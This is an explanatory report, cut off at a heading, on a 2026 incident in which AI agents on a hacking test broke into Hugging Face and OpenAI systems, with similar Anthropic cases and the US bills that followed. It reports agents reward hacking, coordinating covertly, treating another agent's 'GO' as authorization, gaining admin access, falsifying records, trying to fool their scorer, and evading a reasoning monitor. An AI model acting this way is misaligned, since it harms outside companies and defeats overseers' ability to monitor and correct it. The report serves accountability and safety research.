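Around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. This greatly weakened the attack. Nobody has publicly explained why they stopped, though the outside reviewers who later studied the incident think an external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, when nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack.

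### How the two companies found out, 16 to 21 July

On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken in. The company did not know which model was behind it and had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its investigators had first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters rejected the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. So Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. American officials were worried at the time about Chinese open models as a threat, but this one helped an American company investigate an attack by American models.

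On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data.

By then the agents had turned back toward OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 p.m. Universal Time on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to a group of research machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in on its systems, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

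#### The FBI's part

Reuters reported that OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing until after the FBI had been alerted. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* specifies that the hacked company contacted the FBI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeated the Reuters finding and, like Reuters, gave only the order of events. The coverage does not support the claim that the FBI alerted OpenAI. OpenAI says that its own alert started the investigation and that the conversation with Hugging Face settled the matter, which is compatible with the Reuters report.

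OpenAI's version is still somewhat flattering to the company. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in on its systems six days before OpenAI's alert, which concerned something else the agents did later. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done. Reuters' sources, whom Security Affairs quoted, said at least a week passed between the model's first troubling behavior and OpenAI's realization. Counting from the team's observation in late May, the delay was nearly eight weeks.

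### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases, private network and internal messaging. They obtained some private data from datasets that Hugging Face hosts and placed part of it in public repositories on the site.

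Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models, datasets and applications it offers to the public. Developers around the world download these and run them on their own machines, so tampering could have spread the damage to thousands of other organizations. One agent did alter a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

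The most widely repeated figure was 17,000. Hugging Face's investigators worked from a log of "more than 17,000 recorded events", each a single action, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the figure correctly on the first day. The events were all part of one intrusion, which the agents carried out in many small steps. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reworded a later version of the count as "more than 17,600 hacking actions", which sounds like thousands of attacks.

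Another common error was to blame the product that OpenAI was launching. In late July Axios wrote that OpenAI's latest model had "just hacked into Hugging Face". GPT-5.6 Sol did take part, and copies of it ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied some private test data into a public dataset. But the internal research model carried out most of the attack and accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI's wording had encouraged the mistake, because on 21 July the company referred to a "pre-release model", which suggested that a launch was coming. OpenAI corrected this a week later.

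Beyond Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired through its lawyers, helped check OpenAI's main findings, but no one independent of OpenAI has published a check of this claim about customer data and products. The claim also does not cover OpenAI's research systems, which the agents got deep into.

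On 19 July agents from a third, internal model regained administrator control of the package server, using material left over from the earlier attacks. That model belongs to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the final stages. This is consistent with OpenAI's assurance of 28 July that no model planned for release had helped exploit Hugging Face, but that assurance covers only models planned for release and only the exploitation of Hugging Face.

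Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* that he asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and to share the details of the hack so that others could study them.

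### Why the agents did it, according to OpenAI

OpenAI gives four causes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary it published alongside the technical report.

The best known of them is reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Reward hacking means earning that score without doing the task the designers intended. In an example from about a decade ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. OpenAI found more elaborate cases in the training of the internal research model. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, so the training reinforced breaking in.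 During one of the training runs that produced the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as the run went on.

The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked on its task, the more likely it was to use the board. OpenAI had given some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, to measure the agents' maximum ability.

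OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool when they have one. OpenAI believes the forbidden communication arose because the models extended this habit to situations where they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared systems, other agents found them and replied, and the training rewarded the results.

The last cause was that agents adopted one another's goals. One agent initially held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, writing in its reasoning that the task did not call for harming a real company. Then another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. Other agents recognized the attack as unethical and refused to join.

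Besides these four causes, which all concern the models' behavior, OpenAI admits that it had not extended its safeguards to these tests. It already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but it was not running them on ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In a test it devised afterward, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Both results are OpenAI's own and were obtained after the incident, and its technical report describes the experiments behind the second as preliminary.

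### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI invited two nonprofits to examine the agents' behavior: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their findings ran to 91 pages and were published on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

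*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) supported much of OpenAI's account. It found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts "thousands" of agents on the board, probably because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in total. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Together, the agents achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. Some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result.

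ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible, as Wijk and colleagues note. That is more than the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. If both figures are right, the models had produced correct flags for at least about 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. They had presumably cheated on those too, before anyone was checking for it.

#### The motive

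Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI said the models wanted to take the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database, and its technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. But the agents already had the answers. According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within four hours of setting up the board. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them if they had not used the intended flaw. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

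They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have scored perfectly on the first evening. OpenAI acknowledges this in its summary and says that none of the effort improved their scores.

These agents were trying to defeat the process their developer uses to check their work, which changes what a remedy has to do. A developer can keep answers out of reach of agents that only try to steal them, but it cannot do without a way to check their work.

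#### Tampering with the records

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of what happened. These were small, obvious trials, and they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but it did not explain. The discrepancy matters because every account of this incident, including the reviewers', depends on such records. Both reports agree that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

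#### Limits of the review

The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded how the behavior arose in training, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. It could also remove non-public information from the text. The reviewers could not run the internal research model, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They therefore did not verify OpenAI's claim that training taught the model to cheat and to pass messages.

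They also had far too much material to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noted that the model made errors and tended to side with the agents whose records it was reading, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI shut down the internal research model, restricted access to its weights and stopped all training based on it. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It moved risky work into stronger sandboxes, cut most of the sandboxes' connections to the internet and began using its own models to search for weaknesses in its defenses. In training, it is rewarding models for recognizing when a task is broken and stopping work on it, and teaching them to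 distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.

The most promising change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. More monitoring alone would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call had an alert and a fairly accurate explanation and still let the test continue. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation.

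These rules cover unreleased models inside the laboratory, but OpenAI wrote them, and OpenAI decides whether it is keeping them.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, the day after Trump's remark, it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, the earliest in April. The two organizations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

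Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models here did not have to break out of a sandbox. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It identified the company as real and continued. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the Commerce Department had restricted in June, put a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target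 as real.

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The total came to seven runs. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

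These incidents were much smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and Anthropic found no sign that any copy tried to hide what it had done. But the incidents widen the problem. A rule about how developers build their own sandboxes would not have covered a test environment that a contractor had set up, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

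#### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude had apparently believed everything was a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it now thought the models had read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but continued to attack, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that they were in a simulation, so the lower figure may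 not predict what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic also has experimental evidence for the link OpenAI drew between reward hacking and the break-in. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic trained on 80 sets of tasks it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems more than the same model without that training. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, although Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

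METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. OpenAI's reviewers did not have permission to do either. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

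Both companies now rely heavily on monitoring, but Anthropic found a weakness in it. The company tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught its own incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen did reliably catch this kind of behavior.

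## First responses in the White House and Congress, from July 2026

The White House first responded on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's senior technology adviser, had been briefed on the incident and was monitoring the situation. Reuters reported no investigation, new rule or demand on OpenAI. Trump made his remark about controls six days later.

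Sam Altman visited Washington on the day of Trump's remark to brief policymakers on OpenAI's latest model. His visit is weak evidence that a new policy was coming, because OpenAI had been negotiating releases with the administration since June and he would have had reason to go even if nothing had gone wrong.

The proposal for an independent AI regulator was reported in the press, not announced. According to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Bloomberg had reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and fines them, under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version would be a form of self-regulation. Bloomberg's report came out the week before OpenAI's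 disclosure, so the proposal was not a response to it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar idea in an essay. He wanted companies to join voluntarily at first, then be required to join once the body's safety assessments had proved reliable.

Whether such a body could have prevented the break-in depends on how closely it copied FINRA. If it only assessed models before release, it would not have overseen an internal test. But FINRA also examines how firms run their own operations, and an AI body with that power could have inspected OpenAI's sandboxes.

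*White House proposes AI safety measures following OpenAI ‘rogue’ event* (Rayos, 2026), an article in the Philippine Canadian Inquirer, attributes all the proposals it describes to members of Congress, despite its headline. The only White House activity it mentions is Kratsios's monitoring.

An unnamed White House official said that the testing framework required by the June order was complete by its 1 August deadline, but the government did not publish it. On 7 August the Commerce Department's standards institute proposed guidelines for organizations that want to measure the effects of their AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). The order for the framework predated the incident, and guidelines on measuring effects would not show a laboratory how to contain a model.

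### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the government order an AI system shut down. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. So Lieu must have been working on it before the public knew which company's models had attacked Hugging Face.

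The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system they offer to others, for example as an online service. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

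The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might only require slowing a model down or suspending it for certain users.

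A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

#### The exclusion for tests

The definition of a covered incident contains the bill's biggest weakness as a response to the Hugging Face incident. There are four kinds of covered incident:

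- a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws.

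Because the models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test, OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was exempt under the bill. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left. That reply is reasonable, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have sided with OpenAI. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence stating that the exemption ends when a model reaches a system outside the test.

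The bill applies more clearly to the earlier escapes in May, which happened while OpenAI was training models on ordinary tasks, not testing them. If getting onto the internet without permission counts as pursuing an unintended goal, OpenAI would have had to report those escapes in June.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the July OpenAI break-in and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the announcement refers to "deployed" models that go rogue, and OpenAI had never deployed the internal research model outside the company.

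#### What a shutdown order could have done

Even without the exemption, an order would have come too late to help Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test on the evening of 19 July and connected the company's agents to the break-in the next day, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Homeland Security could have learned of the connection before OpenAI only if Hugging Face or the FBI had worked out whose agents they were. OpenAI also already had the means to stop the test, since its staff had chosen on 27 June to let it continue.

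The power would be more useful against a company that knew its model was dangerous and refused to stop it. The sponsors' better argument is that no law requires developers to keep a working off switch, and the government has no clear procedure for using one. In June the Commerce Department had to use an export rule to get Anthropic's models offline, which Lieu's office called awkward. Under the bill, the government would at least have needed a stated kind of incident to act, and would have had to report to Congress and allow a route to court. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar case the month before, saying the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

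DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objected that a shutdown would still depend on the cooperation of private companies, and that models might one day be able to bypass the switch. The daily fines and a provision for on-site inspections partly answer the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss after July, when agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research machines. A model that controls the machines it runs on might be able to interfere with an order to stop. Developers also cannot switch off copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

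### The FRONTIER Act

Six House members, three from each party, introduced a longer bill on the same day. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had been working on it for some time, and it grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and most of the duties accumulate from one tier to the next. Reuters described the bill as requiring security audits by Commerce Department-accredited auditors, which is correct for the largest companies.

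| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does; send the government regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally |
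| Very large frontier developer | Has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by an organization that the Commerce Department has licensed, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor does not need a license and checks whether a company keeps its own promises. The licensed organization has the more important job of judging whether those promises are good enough. It would have access to the company's staff, systems and uncensored records, and the bill expressly extends its work to models the company uses only internally. OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier.

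#### Whether an audit would have found the weakness

A competent assessor looking at OpenAI's hacking tests in the spring would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. The shared package server had an internet connection, OpenAI's monitors were not running on ExploitGym, and from 12 May the agents' notes to one another were on the server. An assessor could have objected to any of this without predicting the attack on Hugging Face.

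But the bill does not specifically require assessors to inspect test environments. Its one express cybersecurity requirement is to protect model weights from theft or tampering. Any other coverage depends on what counts as a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control, so an insecure sandbox around a model trained to be persistent plausibly qualifies. A company could still argue that its test systems are too minor to count. The Commerce Department could settle the question in the detailed regulations it would have to write within 180 days.

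An assessor who reports every six months could also easily miss a faulty test, because laboratories set up new ones constantly. The assessments would not begin until a year after the department had licensed the first organization able to do them.

#### Incident reports

The reporting rule fits the events of June and July better than the audits do. The bill treats "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it harms no one and even if it happens during a test. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The 72 hours would start when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, managers had not understood what technical staff had found, and this wording would make it harder for a company to use that as an excuse.

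If the reporting period had started on 27 June, when the staff traced the alert to ExploitGym, OpenAI would have had to send the Commerce Department a report by 30 June, 11 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Officials would have been required to review it and could have ordered a special assessment. It is uncertain whether they would have acted in time, and whether control of a package server counts as "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

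#### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This shutdown power was mostly missing from early reports on the audits. The government could use it on the basis of a risk alone, while Lieu and Moran's bill requires a covered incident to have already happened.

In an emergency the secretary could issue a provisional order first and make the full finding later. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless renewed. Courts could review a final order, but they could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final order followed it. A person who willfully broke an order could go to prison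 for up to 10 years.

The known damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. But the secretary would have had to judge the risk, and tampering with the models on Hugging Face could have spread to thousands of other organizations. An official who knew in early July that hundreds of hacking agents were loose on the internet could have made a respectable case for an order, but as with the Kill Switch Act, someone would have had to tell the official about them.

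Companies may most like the provision that would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The provision might not have blocked the June letter to Anthropic, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as his reason. A future secretary could probably avoid the procedure in the same way.

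#### The case for the bill and the objections

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's six sponsors, directly connected it to OpenAI, saying such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan emphasized that developers would get one national standard. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect, but said Congress needed something it could pass.

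The national standard would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The sponsors narrowed this part after critics of the draft called it too broad, according to Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive the incident and assessment reports and sue companies that break the rules. This is better for the states than the White House's March framework, which offered no federal duties in return for limiting state powers.

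Some in the industry had complained about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues from the other direction that the bill scarcely sets up the office that would administer it. The text supports this. It gives an under secretary of commerce for AI security a long list of duties, from writing regulations to licensing assessors, but it creates the post only in a line of its definitions, and the only fees it provides for cover the cost of registering companies. Without staff, the office could not read an incident report within 72 hours or respond to it.

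The thresholds could also become too high over time. The Commerce Department can raise them but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A small company could eventually train a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's without being covered by the bill.

### Testing before release and faster reports

Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed that companies with the most powerful models submit them to the National Security Agency for testing before public release. After speaking with OpenAI employees about the incident, he told Reuters that it was "precisely why we need secure testing" with government agencies involved.

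The incident offers only weak support for that proposal. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model, so a rule on releases would not have applied to it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been through weeks of government testing before it went on sale. Warner also wanted agencies to have visibility "throughout the process", which would be more relevant if it included a company's own tests.

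Moran separately introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Counting again from 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the break-in. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in began, and only if the exemption for tests did not apply.

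Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover models inside the companies that build them. The duty to report incidents is the simplest remedy in these bills, because officials and auditors do not need to know in advance where to look.

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act addresses the problem Hugging Face's investigators had when American commercial models refused to help them. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that the United States should support open models good enough that defenders need not rely on Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict such models instead, and said that if they do, they will be obliged to defend the people they have disarmed.

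### Criticism from both parties in August

By early August some of Trump's supporters shared Democrats' complaint that the administration was doing too little to regulate AI. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, said there was "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" in the White House and probably in the national security agencies too. He described himself as an opponent of the administrative state but wanted "at least a rudimentary framework" of regulation. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, called Trump "AWOL" and accused Republicans of focusing on blocking state AI laws. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, mocked the administration's "voluntary" review "that no one has seen".

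The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*, a Reuters report of 6 August, also described the political donations behind the complaint. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025.

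The donations do not prove that Trump held back for the sake of his donors. In June, after Brockman's gift, his administration pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It treated Anthropic much more harshly, but the two companies' relations with the government differed for other reasons, including the Pentagon dispute. The critics' complaints about the response to the break-in were better supported. In the two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House said it was monitoring events, Trump said he was looking at controls, and officials finished a document they were already writing.

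The White House did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Trump came closest to replying in an interview with Punchbowl News, which Reuters reported on 7 August. According to PYMNTS, he said Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business".

That description would not fit the July bills well. Their heaviest requirements apply to a few very large companies, and neither bill would make a company get the government's permission before every release. His complaint also seemed to conflict with his remark nine days earlier, unless he meant controls from the White House rather than Congress. A much stricter bill followed the next month.

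### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Vermont Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and published it on 23 September. The announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar define in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval, a form of licensing, before deploying an advanced system. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors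 call the "corporate death penalty".

Another part of the bill is more relevant to the July incident. It prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system, even for internal use, if the system has any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that these traits include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the ability to automate AI research.

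Under that rule, OpenAI could not legally have kept the internal research model, so this is the only one of these bills that would have outlawed the model itself as well as regulating its use. The new department would also have monitored frontier systems throughout their development and supervised the removal of abilities such as unauthorized hacking. But a developer normally learns how well a model can hack by testing it, and by then it already possesses the model. The bill would have to allow for possession during such testing, which is when OpenAI lost control.

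The sponsors go so far because they do not think anyone can control a system smarter than people. Sanders told the Associated Press that such a system "could act independently of human control". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill imposes penalties based on what systems might do, and that its criminal penalties cover people who were reckless but did not intend to break the law. The magazine's best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors said current models can already hack into computers and automate research. If that description is accurate, the bill would ban every American AI laboratory's leading products. Supporters might accept that because they want a pause,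 but it would make the permanent part of the bill much broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, took a position in between. He has called for a federal AI agency since 2023 and thought a pause, even one of several years, might be necessary, but he opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic ban would not wait for other countries to join.

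### Where the bills stood in early December

None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's tracking page *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee also due to consider parts of it. Lieu said on CNBC on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act this year, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The Sanders and Casar bill had been unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress from the start. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

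In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support it. METR, the nonprofit that had helped review the Hugging Face incident, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's part in the research. A narrow bill would probably be easier to pass, but a ban on self-improvement alone would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July, because they were taking a hacking test.

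## The unpublished framework for testing AI models, August to October 2026

The testing framework sets out how the voluntary review under Trump's June order works. It was the first AI control the administration completed after his remark. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was ready, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By early December there was no sign that the White House had published it.

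Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios reported in September that they relied largely on memory because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the text. Their accounts agree on the main points but may be wrong in detail.

### What the framework contains

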